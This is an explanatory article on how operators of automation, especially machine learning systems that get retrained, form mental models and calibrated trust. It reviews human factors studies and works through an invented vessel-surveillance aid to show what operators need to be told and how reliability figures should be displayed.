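# Feedback about machine learning and performance to support operators' mental models of automation

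## Mental models, situation awareness and machines that keep learning

People who work with automation often spend more time supervising a machine than doing the task themselves. A pilot monitors an autopilot, a driver watches a car steer, and an analyst checks images that software has sorted. An operator is anyone who supervises an automated system, acts on its advice or takes over from it. To do this well, operators need some knowledge of what the machine can do, how it works and when it fails. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, call an operator's lasting beliefs about these things a mental model. Operators build this model from training, experience and feedback, which is the information they receive about the machine's performance and condition. Feedback is harder to design when the machine learns, because retraining can change the behaviour operators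 have come to expect.

In a hypothetical example, a maritime surveillance operator follows ship traffic on a screen, and a software aid flags vessels that look suspicious. The aid is right in 70% of cases. Its developers then retrain it on new data, after which it is right in 90%. These numbers are also invented, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Mental models and situation awareness

After some months, the surveillance operator believes that the aid gets about seven in ten cases right, and she has some idea of which ships it tends to get wrong. These beliefs form her mental model of the aid. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of research on the concept, defines mental models as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. These models are simplifications, and they can be useful even when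 they are false. The review cites Donald Norman's observation that people pressed a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. The habit works, and it doesn't require them to understand the calculator.

Mental models change slowly. Some researchers think they develop gradually, while others think they change in spurts, when a person encounters a new model that can replace the old one. If the second group is right, feedback that steadily reports a few results at a time may not change an operator's old belief until someone offers a better one.

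Situation awareness concerns the present moment. The standard definition, by Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. When an operator works with a machine, the machine is part of the situation at every level. Suppose a tanker slows down ten miles offshore. The surveillance operator perceives the drop in speed and the aid's flag (level 1). She comprehends that tankers don't normally stop there, and that the flag is based on a patchy radar track (level 2). She projects where the tanker will be in twenty minutes, and whether the aid will still have a usable track by then (level 3).

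A rough way to tell a mental model from situation awareness is to ask whether the knowledge would still be useful tomorrow. Knowing that an aid is weak on small boats is part of the mental model, while knowing that it has just lost its radar feed is part of situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field by a National Academies expert committee, similarly describes people as continually updating a model of the current situation within mental models that are more general and more static. Some knowledge can shift from one category to the other. Who does which task used to be a stable fact about a job, and so part of the mental model. But the committee points out that when people and machines hand tasks back and forth during the work, the operator has to keep track of who is doing what from minute to minute.

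Mental models and situation awareness shape each other. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes how a mental model directs an operator's attention to the information that matters and helps her combine it to comprehend the situation and project how it will develop. For example, an operator who believes that the aid is weak on small boats will double-check a flagged dinghy. She also revises her model based on what she notices from case to case, so a mistaken belief can sustain itself. If she believes that the aid never misses a tanker, she will not check for tankers and will not find the one that it missed.

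### Reliance and calibrated trust

Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. The paper separates the two because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a tool and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, while one who doubts it may follow it anyway on a busy night. A designer therefore cannot infer from increased use that operators trust a machine more, let alone that they are right to.

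Operators' trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. The corresponding failures of reliance are misuse and disuse. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so that the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

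The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report on the future of autonomous systems, calls for trust that reflects how well a system performs a particular task in a particular situation. Trust calibrated this way can't be one overall level, even if that level matches the machine's average. Suppose the vessel aid reaches its 70% by being nearly always right about large ships and little better than chance about small ones. An operator who gives every flag the same moderate trust will then trust the aid too little on large ships and too much on small ones. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that trust should change when capability changes. If the aid improves from 70% to 90% and the operator's trust barely changes, her resolution is poor.

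### How operators lose track

People who only monitor automation end up "out of the loop". According to the U.S. Air Force report, they are slow to detect that something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what it is and intervene. The report gives three causes. Interfaces often omit needed information and give little feedback on the state of the system. Monitoring demands sustained attention, which can decline after as little as 30 minutes. People also process information passively when they watch a task, rather than actively as they would when doing it. Feedback can directly address the first cause. It is less clear that it can do much about the other two, because operators still have to watch even a better display.

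The problem has a long history in aviation. Endsley cites 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly. She also describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. On this view, improving the machine leaves the problem in place and may well make it worse. When the vessel aid is at 90%, its operator has fewer reasons to look closely than she did at 70%, so she will be less prepared for the errors that remain.

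Operators may not notice the loss. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley reports, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. She thinks both can be true because a driver who does not have to steer can look around more but at other times lets their attention drift, which makes awareness more variable. People are also poor at recognizing when their own awareness is low.

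Even attentive operators can experience an automation surprise, in which the automation does something other than what they expect. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, list three possible origins: an undetected failure in a sensor or other system, an interface that gives too little information, and a wrong or incomplete mental model. To study mental models, they gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of aircraft doing something unexpected while the automation worked as its designers intended, and asked why it had happened. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. All 178 of these pilots answered the takeoff scenario, and 89 answered each of the others.

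An explanation was "complete" if it described how the conditions produced the behaviour, and "correct", the minimum for passing, if it gave an accurate cause but not the mechanism. The percentages below are the shares of pilots whose explanations all passed.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that guides it to the runway, then turned back towards it | Too sharp an angle, too much speed or too little distance, just as in manual flight | 83.1% |
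| Kept climbing after the pilot set a new, lower altitude | The automation had already entered a mode in which it does not respond to new altitudes | 49.4% |
| Climbed straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | The automation holds the takeoff track up to an altitude that most cockpits do not announce | 48.3% |
| Kept its heading after the pilot entered a change of runway | The change can leave a gap in the stored flight plan | 29.2% |
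| Missed the altitude limits on a descent that the pilot had programmed properly | The result depends on position, speed and energy, through calculations that the pilot cannot see | 21.3% |

The abstract gives the range of complete and correct answers as 19% to 86%. Those figures match the numbers of pilots, 19 of 89 for the descent and 86 of 178 for the takeoff, so somebody seems to have copied counts as percentages. The true range is 21.3% to 83.1%.

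Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation becomes more complex. This is plausible, but they report no separate measure of complexity, and their five scenarios differ in many ways. In the two with the lowest scores, for instance, the pilot cannot easily see the data that the flight computer uses, which better feedback could fix. The questionnaire also warned pilots that some events might not apply to their current aircraft, so some of the failures may involve unfamiliar equipment. Explaining an event on paper also differs from handling it in flight.

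More troublingly, flight experience did not predict the scores, and neither did experience with automation or the source of a pilot's training. The captains in the sample reported an average of more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,000, but the extra hours were not associated with better scores. Pilots who saw the flight management system as more predictable did give better explanations, but this could equally mean that understanding a machine makes it seem predictable or that seeing it as predictable helps pilots understand it.

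### What learning changes

A flight management system follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, so a pilot who finally understands why it ignored a command can use that knowledge for years. Learning automation is a system whose behaviour changes through training on new data, either during use or between versions, so what an operator learns about it may stop being true.

Endsley gives two reasons why people find it harder to form an accurate mental model of a machine learning system. First, machine learning produces no distinct, readable rules, and even developers often do not know which features of a situation the system uses, so operators build their models from experience and often get them wrong. Second, the system's logic and capabilities can change, and users may not know about the change or may be unable to update their models.

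The second reason leads to errors even among operators who once understood the aid correctly. Before the retraining, the surveillance operator was right to believe that three in ten of the aid's verdicts were wrong, and right to check them all. Afterwards only one in ten is wrong, so her belief is out of date, and her caution takes up time that she could spend on ships the aid has not flagged. If the retraining had made the aid worse, keeping her old belief would have led her to overtrust it, which is the more dangerous mistake.

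What an operator can be told about a change depends greatly on how the system learns. A system that learns during use may change a little with every case, so there is no specific date on which to announce a change. Copies of the system can also learn different lessons and come to behave differently. The U.S. Air Force report raises this possibility, which would make it hard for an operator to carry expectations from one copy to the next. With periodic retraining, behaviour stays the same between versions and changes abruptly with each new one. The vessel aid is retrained this way, which is easier on the operator in one respect, because the developers know when the change happens and can compare the old version with the new.

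A third arrangement is to train the system once and then stop it from learning. The operator then doesn't have to adjust to changes in the machine, but the conditions in which it is used can still change. The same report raises the question of whether learning algorithms frozen after training would be as brittle as older automation, working well only in the conditions their developers foresaw. If smugglers switch to a type of boat that is rare in the training data, the aid can become less accurate even though its software has not changed, and the operator's beliefs about its performance may no longer hold.

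Most of the evidence on how operators lose track of automation, including the pilot study and the accident record, comes from systems that do not learn. Endsley argues that the old problems carry over to systems that do, since people still have to oversee and correct them. This seems right, but it leaves open how operators cope with the new problem of a machine that changes. The National Academies committee asked researchers working to improve people's awareness of AI systems to consider learning-enabled systems as distinct from static ones. Results from one kind of system are evidence about the other only by analogy.

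### Performance, state and learning feedback

An operator's knowledge of how well the aid has performed, what condition it is in now, or what it has learned from training can be out of date, and the operator needs different information to correct each.

Performance feedback shows the operator how often, and in which cases, the machine has been right or wrong. For the vessel aid, it might be a figure, such as "right in 70% of cases", or a list of last week's flags with what the patrol boats found. It mainly affects the mental model, because the operator can use the machine's past record to judge the next case.

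State feedback covers what the machine is doing now, how confident it is and how close it is to its limits. Examples are a notice that the aid has lost one of its radar feeds and a mark showing low confidence in its flag on this tanker. State feedback mainly supports situation awareness, and it quickly goes out of date.

Learning feedback covers what the machine has learned, what remains uncertain and what retraining has changed. It is easy to confuse with a confidence mark because both can indicate uncertainty. Low confidence in a flag applies to one ship at one time, whereas a statement that the aid's training data included few small wooden boats applies to every such boat until the next retraining. The operator can use that statement to anticipate problems with these boats before any occur.

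All of this contributes to a system's transparency, the degree to which it shows the operator its state, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The situation awareness-based agent transparency model sorts this information into levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. But a display can show a system's current state in detail without showing that the system has changed. On the morning after the retraining, the vessel aid could show its confidence in every flag and the condition of every radar feed, and the operator would still not know that last month's error rate no longer applied. Unless somebody told her, she would have to infer it from the flags, over however many ships that took.

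## Deciding what operators need to know before they start

Somebody has to decide what the surveillance operator should believe about the vessel aid before her first shift, because its developers know far more about it than she could use and she has limited time to learn. A designer can do this by listing the beliefs that should make up her mental model of the aid. Trainers can then teach from the list, and interface designers can use it to see which beliefs will go out of date and need a display to keep them current.

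### Working back from decisions

The list of what an operator needs to know is easiest to write by starting from her decisions, since a belief can help her work only if it changes what she does. For example, she must decide whether to check the radar track behind a flag before sending a patrol boat. To make that decision, she needs to know that the aid is nearly always right about large ships but little better than chance about small ones. The list can leave out the number of layers in the aid's neural network, which wouldn't affect her decision.

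It also helps to ask how each decision could go wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, lists five possible outcomes: misuse, disuse, proper use, proper disuse and error. Proper use means accepting the automation's output when it is right, and proper disuse means replacing a wrong output with the right answer. An error occurs when the operator replaces one wrong answer with another.

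In the patrol boat decision, operators would misuse the aid if they believed it was as good on dinghies as on tankers. Disuse could result if they heard about its trouble with dinghies and concluded that it was bad at everything. To prevent both mistakes, a briefing should cover the aid's strengths as well as its weaknesses. An operator who rightly rejects a flag but then misjudges the ship needs more training in judging ships, which feedback about the aid won't provide.

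Each belief should be specific enough to be true or false. An operator who is told only that "the aid is unreliable on small boats" can't tell whether to check one verdict in ten or all of them. If she knows that about half of the aid's verdicts on boats under 15 metres are wrong, she can see that she needs to check every one, and an evaluator can later ask her for the figure. With learning automation, each statement should also include the software version it applies to, because the next retraining may make it false.

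### Lyons's models

A designer who derives the list only from decisions may overlook whole kinds of knowledge, so comparing it with a framework is useful. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, divides the information a robot should help people understand into several groups, called "models". Lyons uses "robot" for any system that operates autonomously under some uncertainty, so the scheme can also cover software.

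The intentional model covers why the system exists and how it behaves in general, including its priorities and whether it can override a human order. Operators need to be taught this even though it can seem obvious. Suppose the developers built the vessel aid to find smugglers. An operator who thinks it flags anything unusual may assume that a drifting yacht is safe because the aid hasn't flagged it, when the aid was not designed to detect ships in distress.

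The task model covers the system's current goal, its progress towards that goal, what it can do in these conditions and what errors it has made. Lyons's example is a search and rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows the robot's task can tell whether the hovering is expected, because the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, or a sign of trouble, because it should be flying back to base.

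The analytical model covers how the system makes decisions. Suppose the robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over more of the navigation if she learns that someone has tampered with the sensors. Lyons also describes an environment model, which covers the terrain, weather, threats and time limits that the robot has detected. He adds that the robot should convey its information about its human partners, such as who is responsible for which task.

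Lyons's advice on where each kind of information belongs is the most useful part for someone planning a briefing. Lyons considers training crucial for the intentional and analytical models, which are background knowledge. Practice with the robot can teach the task and environment models, and displays can support the task, analytical and environment models during the work. Some subjects therefore need both training and displays. Training can teach the surveillance operator that a patchy radar track makes the aid less reliable, but she needs a display to know when the track is patchy. Lyons argues mainly from plausibility, and acknowledges that few studies had examined how transparency affects how well people and robots perform together.

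### The three levels of the SAT model

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model covers some of the same topics, but Chen and colleagues designed it for displays. They use "agent" to mean software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it accounted for. Level 3 is its projected outcomes, its likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those projections.

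*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display of this kind for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At level 1, soldiers see the mule's location, current goal and remaining resources. At level 2, they see the main reason for its plan, such as saving time. Level 3 adds its predicted arrival time and resource use. Several experiments have tested displays built on these levels in simulated missions.

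According to Chen and colleagues, operators do not always need all three SAT levels. Unlike Endsley's levels of situation awareness, the SAT levels do not build on one another, and an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues also do not expect transparency always to raise trust. An operator who sees more of how an unreliable agent works should trust it less, so a briefing can succeed by lowering trust in such an agent.

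The SAT model lists what a display should show, but it can also help a designer decide what to teach operators beforehand. An operator can use a displayed item only if she already knows what it implies. When the mule's display gives "time" as the motive, a soldier has to know what the mule will give up for speed, and whether that includes the squad's cover. For each item on a planned display, the designer can ask what the operator must already believe to use it, and add that belief to the list of things to teach.

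### What a learning system adds

Neither framework, in its original form, deals much with machines that change. To address this gap, Fallon and Blaha (2018) propose in *Improving Automation Transparency* that operators of a machine learning system need further information.

Operators should first know that the system learns. Fallon and Blaha suggest explaining this in training or when the operator first uses the system. Operators should also know which of their actions teach it. Fallon and Blaha give the example of a system that recommends products and learns only from users' ratings. A user who doesn't know this may never rate anything, and the recommendations won't improve. Operators can also teach a system the wrong thing without realizing it. Suppose the vessel aid's developers retrain it on the flags that operators dismiss, treating each dismissal as evidence that the vessel was harmless.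 An operator who dismisses flags just to clear her screen will then teach the aid to ignore smugglers.

Operators have limited patience for teaching a system. Fallon and Blaha cite research in which users became frustrated when a system repeatedly asked them whether it was right or wrong, and they warn that such users may stop answering. A system can reduce this burden by learning from operators' ordinary work, but operators then need to know which of their actions the system learns from, as the example of the dismissed flags shows.

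Operators should also know how quickly and smoothly the system is likely to improve. Some systems improve steadily with each piece of input, while others improve unevenly. A system may improve little or not at all at first, and it may overcorrect early on and make new errors. An operator who expects steady progress could give up on a system that is developing normally.

Fallon and Blaha also want operators to know the system's performance ceiling. If the system is unlikely ever to exceed 80% reliability, an operator waiting for 100% will take every later error as a sign of failure. Fallon and Blaha acknowledge that developers sometimes cannot predict the ceiling or the speed of learning. In that case, they recommend giving operators easy access to the system's past record, so operators can judge how fast it has improved and where it seems to be levelling off.

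This list is sensible, but it is written for systems that improve. Retraining can also make a system worse, either in general or on one kind of case, and operators should know that before they start. They should also be told the conditions under which a performance ceiling applies. The vessel aid's ceiling depends on its radar as well as its training, and may be much lower for small boats than for large ones. Past records have a similar weakness, because they describe how the system learned from past data, which future data may not resemble.

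### How much to show

Fallon and Blaha also propose varying the amount of information, which they call the level of transparency. It ranges from no information to a prominent display of the system's performance and reasoning, with details in a menu in between. They suggest setting it according to how reliable the system is, how familiar the operator is with it and how serious an error would be.

When errors do little harm, an experienced operator of a reliable system may need very little information, and more could distract her. A newcomer to the same system, which other people may already have trained, should see a lot because she has not yet had the chance to find out how reliable it is. One suggestion for low-harm errors is a display that shows less as reliability and familiarity grow. When errors do serious harm, every operator should see a lot, regardless of their experience or the system's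 performance.

Fallon and Blaha propose this adaptive display but report no experiment comparing it with a fixed one. According to Endsley's automation conundrum, operators lose awareness as automation becomes more reliable, and this design would remove information at the same point. The exception for serious errors helps, but a single job can include both minor and serious ones. Wrongly flagging a fishing boat may waste an hour, while missing a smuggler can do far more harm. Familiarity is also harder to define when the machine learns. An operator who has used the vessel aid for two years is still new to the version released this morning, so a display that has gradually shown less should show more again after each retraining.

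### What people learn from experience alone

Organizations often leave operators to learn a system by using it. Fallon and Blaha object that trial and error is slow, leads to mistakes and may never reveal how the system reaches its results. The best test of this among the studies here involved drivers.

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the car in front. They recruited 39 drivers and analysed data from 37. Six times over about six months, the drivers answered 23 questions, eight about what the system does and 15 about its limits, such as the fact that it does not react to a stationary object in the road. They also rated their confidence in their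 answers.

The average score rose from 68.6% in week 1 to 74.9% in week 24. A change of that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time if nothing had really changed, so it misses the usual 5% cut-off. Knowledge of what the system does was high from the start, at 89.5%, and ended at 87.8%. Knowledge of its limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, which also just missed the cut-off, and about a third of owners' answers about limits were still wrong after six months. Owners' confidence in their answers increased much more clearly, from 70.6% to 84.1%.

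The averages conceal large differences. Carney and colleagues sorted the drivers into four groups by their final scores and confidence:

| Group in week 24 | Drivers | Final score | Change in score (points) | Final confidence | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high confidence | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| High score, lower confidence | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
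| Low score, high confidence | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
| Low score, low confidence | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The confidence percentages can't be compared directly with the scores, because a driver with no confidence would still get 25% on this scale. Sorting drivers by their final scores also creates some of the pattern, since those who happened to do well on the last test will tend to look as if they improved. Still, the third group is worrying, because 12 of the 37 owners finished the study confident and often wrong, and people like them have little reason to look for better information.

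Carney and colleagues then compared the owners with drivers from an earlier study, in which they had used screening and training to form one group with strong mental models and one with weak ones. The owners' scores fell between those of the two groups. In a driving simulator, 27 of the owners also faced situations that the cruise control could not handle. When the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a slow motorcycle, the strong group reacted faster than the owners. In the other two situations the researchers analysed, these two groups did not differ significantly.

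Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) conclude in the journal version of *Longer-term exposure vs training* that six months of use did not bring owners up to the level of people who had received a short but extensive introduction. That is probably right about the scores, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the trained group had also passed a screening and the owners had learned on cars with different cruise control systems.

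Experience teaches drivers little about a system's limits, probably in part because they seldom reach them. Carney and colleagues cite an on-road study of 15 drivers whose knowledge levelled off after the fifth of ten drives, and who seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, exposed drivers to such limits in a simulator. Sixteen people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control drove four times, about a week apart, and met five situations at the limits of the system's abilities on each drive. One group met only routine situations, while the other also met rare ones.

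Drivers' understanding improved with repeated exposure, and improved more among those who encountered the rare situations. Those drivers also reported a higher workload and less trust. Lower trust may be appropriate after seeing a system fail, but the survey measured only how much people trusted the cruise control, so we can't tell whether their trust was better calibrated. The result is a reason to include staged failures in training and test whether they work, but a study of 16 participants can't prove that they do.

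### Reading about a machine or practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of instruction, a document and a practice round. Its 60 participants, 20 in each of three groups, played a surveillance game in which they flew one aircraft and an artificial agent flew another. Each pair had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons that some targets carried. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, which could damage the aircraft. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the human's, so it made sense to let the agent identify the weapons.

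One group read a six-page document on how the agent plans its path, what it does well and badly, and how it makes decisions. The researchers based it on the "model cards" that developers write to describe machine learning models. Another group played a practice round with the agent, in which mistakes had no consequences. The control group learned only that the agent would help and how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

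The three groups scored almost the same. The control group averaged 1,275 points per round, the readers 1,287 and the practice group 1,295. Their situation awareness was also similar. But participants who had read the document or practised were more likely to send the agent after weapons, especially in the first two rounds. The control group moved towards the same strategy later, so preparation seems to have given the others a head start rather than a lasting advantage.

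Reading and practice also had different side effects. Most of the players who left all the danger to the agent had read the document. This approach reliably earned about 1,300 points, but the agent could not identify every weapon in time alone, so these players missed the bonus for finishing early. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, while six participants in the other groups hesitated to try this mode once points were at stake. However, the practice group reported significantly more effort and frustration.

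It is unclear whether either method improved people's mental models. On a quiz with three questions about what the agent would do, readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, the practice group 1.84 and the control group 1.50, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each question appears to offer two answers, in which case guessing would also average 1.50. One question depended on an exact threshold. The agent favours a quarter of the map only if it contains at least seven more unknown targets than the next densest quarter, and the question described a lead of six. Only 45% of the readers got it right.

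That result fits what participants said in interviews. Most thought that the agent's two formulas for setting priorities were too complex to use during play. They valued knowing roughly how the agent chose targets and planned its path, which 23 people mentioned, and its strengths and weaknesses, which 13 mentioned. Knowing either can change a decision in the middle of a round, when nobody has time to calculate a formula.

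Some participants without a background in AI also assumed that every machine learning system keeps learning while people use it. A surveillance operator who believed this would expect the vessel aid to stop making a mistake as soon as she corrected it. If the aid changes only when its developers retrain it, the briefing needs to include that fact. Experience with AI did not guarantee a better mental model. Among participants who had read the document or practised, those with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, against 2.11 for those without it. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced participants relied on preconceptions that did not fit this agent.

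Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration. They did not test the combination, but it seems reasonable because the methods have different side effects. Their agent followed fixed rules, and the driving studies did not examine systems that learn, so none of these experiments shows how well people's preparation still helps them after the machine changes.

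### A list for the vessel aid

The table applies this method to the surveillance operator, again with invented details. The developers retrain the aid every few months, using dismissed flags and reports from patrol boats.

| Decision | Needed belief | Source of that belief |
|---|---|---|
| Send a patrol boat straight away or check the track first | The aid is nearly always right about large ships, but about half of its verdicts on small boats are wrong | Briefing with test results by vessel size, then practice on old cases with known outcomes |
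| Look through unflagged traffic or leave it to the aid | The aid looks only for signs of smuggling, so an unflagged ship may still be in distress | Briefing on the aid's purpose |
| Keep using the aid when a radar feed fails | Its verdicts are less reliable when the track is patchy | Practice with a staged failure, and a display that shows when a feed is down |
| Dismiss a flag or leave it open | The developers will use a dismissal as evidence that the vessel was harmless | Briefing, with a reminder next to the dismiss button |
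| Report a repeated mistake or wait for the aid to correct itself | The aid does not change between retrainings, and the next version may still make the same mistake | Briefing, and the record of earlier versions |
| Stop checking flags as the aid improves | With the present radar, the developers do not expect it to be right more than about 90% of the time | Developers' estimate, corrected by the aid's record |
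| Keep old habits after a retraining | Error rates from the old version may no longer apply | Briefing beforehand, then a notice with each new version |

These beliefs have to come from a briefing because the operator could learn only some of them on the job. She would discover the problem with small boats only if the patrols reported back to her, and then only for boats they had visited. She would never learn of a smuggler whom the aid missed and nobody stopped. The effect of careless dismissals would show up months later, mixed in with the effects of everything else that had changed in the new version.

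Filling in the last column can also show that a belief has no source. For example, the developers may never have tested the aid separately on small boats. Until they do, the operator should know that nobody has measured how well it does on small boats, and she should check every one.

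## Reporting how often the machine is right

If nobody tells the surveillance operator that retraining has raised the vessel aid's accuracy from 70% to 90%, she can work it out from what happened to each ship, but only after she has seen enough results. A display of the aid's record could help her learn this sooner, but if its average includes too many cases from before the retraining, it can be as out of date as her own belief.

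### Learning from one result at a time

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) studied how people form such estimates in a task much like hers. They reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which students sorted vessels on a display into six types. For each vessel, the participant chose a type, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could accept or reject it. The correct answer then appeared, and the participant used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next vessel. The analysis covers 240 people, who each classified 120 or 160 vessels.

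In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. One group had an aid that was right 90% of the time for 40 vessels, 30% for the next 40 and 90% again for the last 80. For two other groups, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. On average, participants' estimates followed these changes slowly and never fully caught up. The latest result also strongly affected each estimate.

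A simple error-correction rule, which psychologists call the delta rule, describes this kind of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves the operator's estimate. An operator who expects 70% and learns at a rate of 0.1 moves to 73% after a correct verdict and to 63% after a wrong one. The wrong verdict moves her further because it differs more from what she expected. Each new result reduces the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, but never to zero.

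Strickland and colleagues compared seven models of learning, along with a baseline in which people learn nothing:

| Model | How a person would estimate reliability |
|---|---|
| Static Bayesian | Gives every result equal weight, on the assumption that reliability never changes |
| Error correction | Moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each result |
| Two-speed error correction | Keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and uses the fast one only when the two are far apart |
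| Recency-based memory | Recalls a single past result, usually a recent one |
| Last result or average | Uses either the latest result or the average of all of them |
| Contingent sampling | Recalls what followed similar runs of results in the past |
| "If it ain't broke" | Keeps the estimate until there is strong evidence against it, then jumps to a new one |

They fitted each model to each participant's series of estimates and penalised models with more adjustable parameters. The two-speed model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. The recency-based memory model fitted best in the other condition, but only because one participant had an unusual pattern of answers.

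In one condition, the average values for the two-speed model were a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 31 points for switching to the fast estimate. Suppose someone with these values starts with both estimates at 90%. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 58%. The gap is just under the threshold, so this person answers 87%. After a second error in a row, the fast estimate falls to 38% and the gap exceeds the threshold, so the answer drops to 38%. One correct verdict brings the answer back to 85%. Real answers are noisier, and few people will have exactly the average values.

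By the same arithmetic, people may be slower to notice an improvement than a decline. If both estimates start at 70%, the fast one can rise by at most 30 points, which is too little to cross the threshold, so the person would keep using the slow one. That estimate would reach only about 75% after ten cases at 90% accuracy. Strickland and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it depends on the exact threshold. If it is right, operators need more help to notice that a machine has improved than to notice that it has started to fail.

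In every condition, the static Bayesian model best described fewer than one in ten of the participants for whom one model was clearly better than the others. The participants behaved as if the machine could change. This matters for display design because the figure a display is most likely to show is a lifetime average, which, like the static model, assumes that the machine does not change.

However, participants also reacted to meaningless results. They raised their estimates after a correct recommendation, even though it made the next one slightly less likely to be correct, because each block of vessels had a fixed number of correct recommendations.

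Participants also learned in different ways. Depending on the condition, the "if it ain't broke" model fit best for 9% to 37% of the people with a clear result, and those examined more closely hardly reacted to the latest outcome. Another 7% to 47% showed no sign of learning, though some of them may not have tried. Beliefs about a machine may therefore change gradually in some people and in spurts in others. A designer shouldn't assume that every operator will notice a change from the results alone.

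Conditions in the experiments were also easier than in most jobs. Participants had one task and learned the correct answer immediately. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busier operators may stop tracking the aid and rely on their earlier judgement. The aid's errors were unrelated to the type of vessel, so participants could not discover a weakness like the vessel aid's trouble with small boats.

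### Lag and noise

If a display gives old cases a lot of weight, it is slow to reflect a change in the machine's accuracy, but if it gives them little weight, the figure jumps around by chance. A person learning from results has the same problem.

Suppose the surveillance operator has seen the results of 50 cases from the old version of the aid, which was right in 35. She then sees ten cases from the new version, which is right in nine. The table shows the average estimate each of three methods would produce at this point, and how much that estimate would typically vary by chance.

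| Method | Average estimate | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average of all 60 cases | 73% | 6 points |
| Error correction from 70% at a rate of 0.1 | 83% | 6 points |
| Average of the last ten cases | 90% | 9.5 points |

The lifetime average is (35 + 9) / 60, or about 73%, and would reach 85% only after 150 cases from the new version. The error-correction rule removes a tenth of the remaining gap per case on average, so ten cases shrink the original 20-point gap to 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7 points. The average of the last ten cases includes none from the old version, so it centres on the true 90%. But its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an average, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9.5 points.

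An error of that size can mislead an operator. About 7% of the time, the new version will get seven or fewer out of ten cases right and look no better than the old one, while the old version would get nine or ten right about 15% of the time and look as good as the new one. A window of 50 cases cuts the standard error to about 4 points, but the figure will then include some of the old version's results until the new version has handled 50 cases.

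As a compromise, the display could use two windows, much as the two-speed model does. It could show the average over a long window and add a warning when the average over a short window differs from it by more than chance would explain. None of the studies here tested this. The right setting would depend on whether a false warning or a late one does more harm.

Developers who retrain a system periodically can avoid most of this problem, because they know when it changed. They can restart the count with each version and start the operator with a test result. If they test the new version on 1,000 past ships with known outcomes that they did not use for training, and it is right 90% of the time, the standard error is about one percentage point. The display might then read "Version 5: right in 900 of 1,000 test cases, and in 9 of 10 since Monday". It should keep the two figures separate, because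 a gap between them may mean that current traffic differs from the test cases. A system that learns from every case has no distinct versions, so its designers have to use a moving average.

Counts are also more informative than bare percentages. "9 of 10" and "90 of 100" are both 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for ten cases and from 83% to 94% for a hundred.

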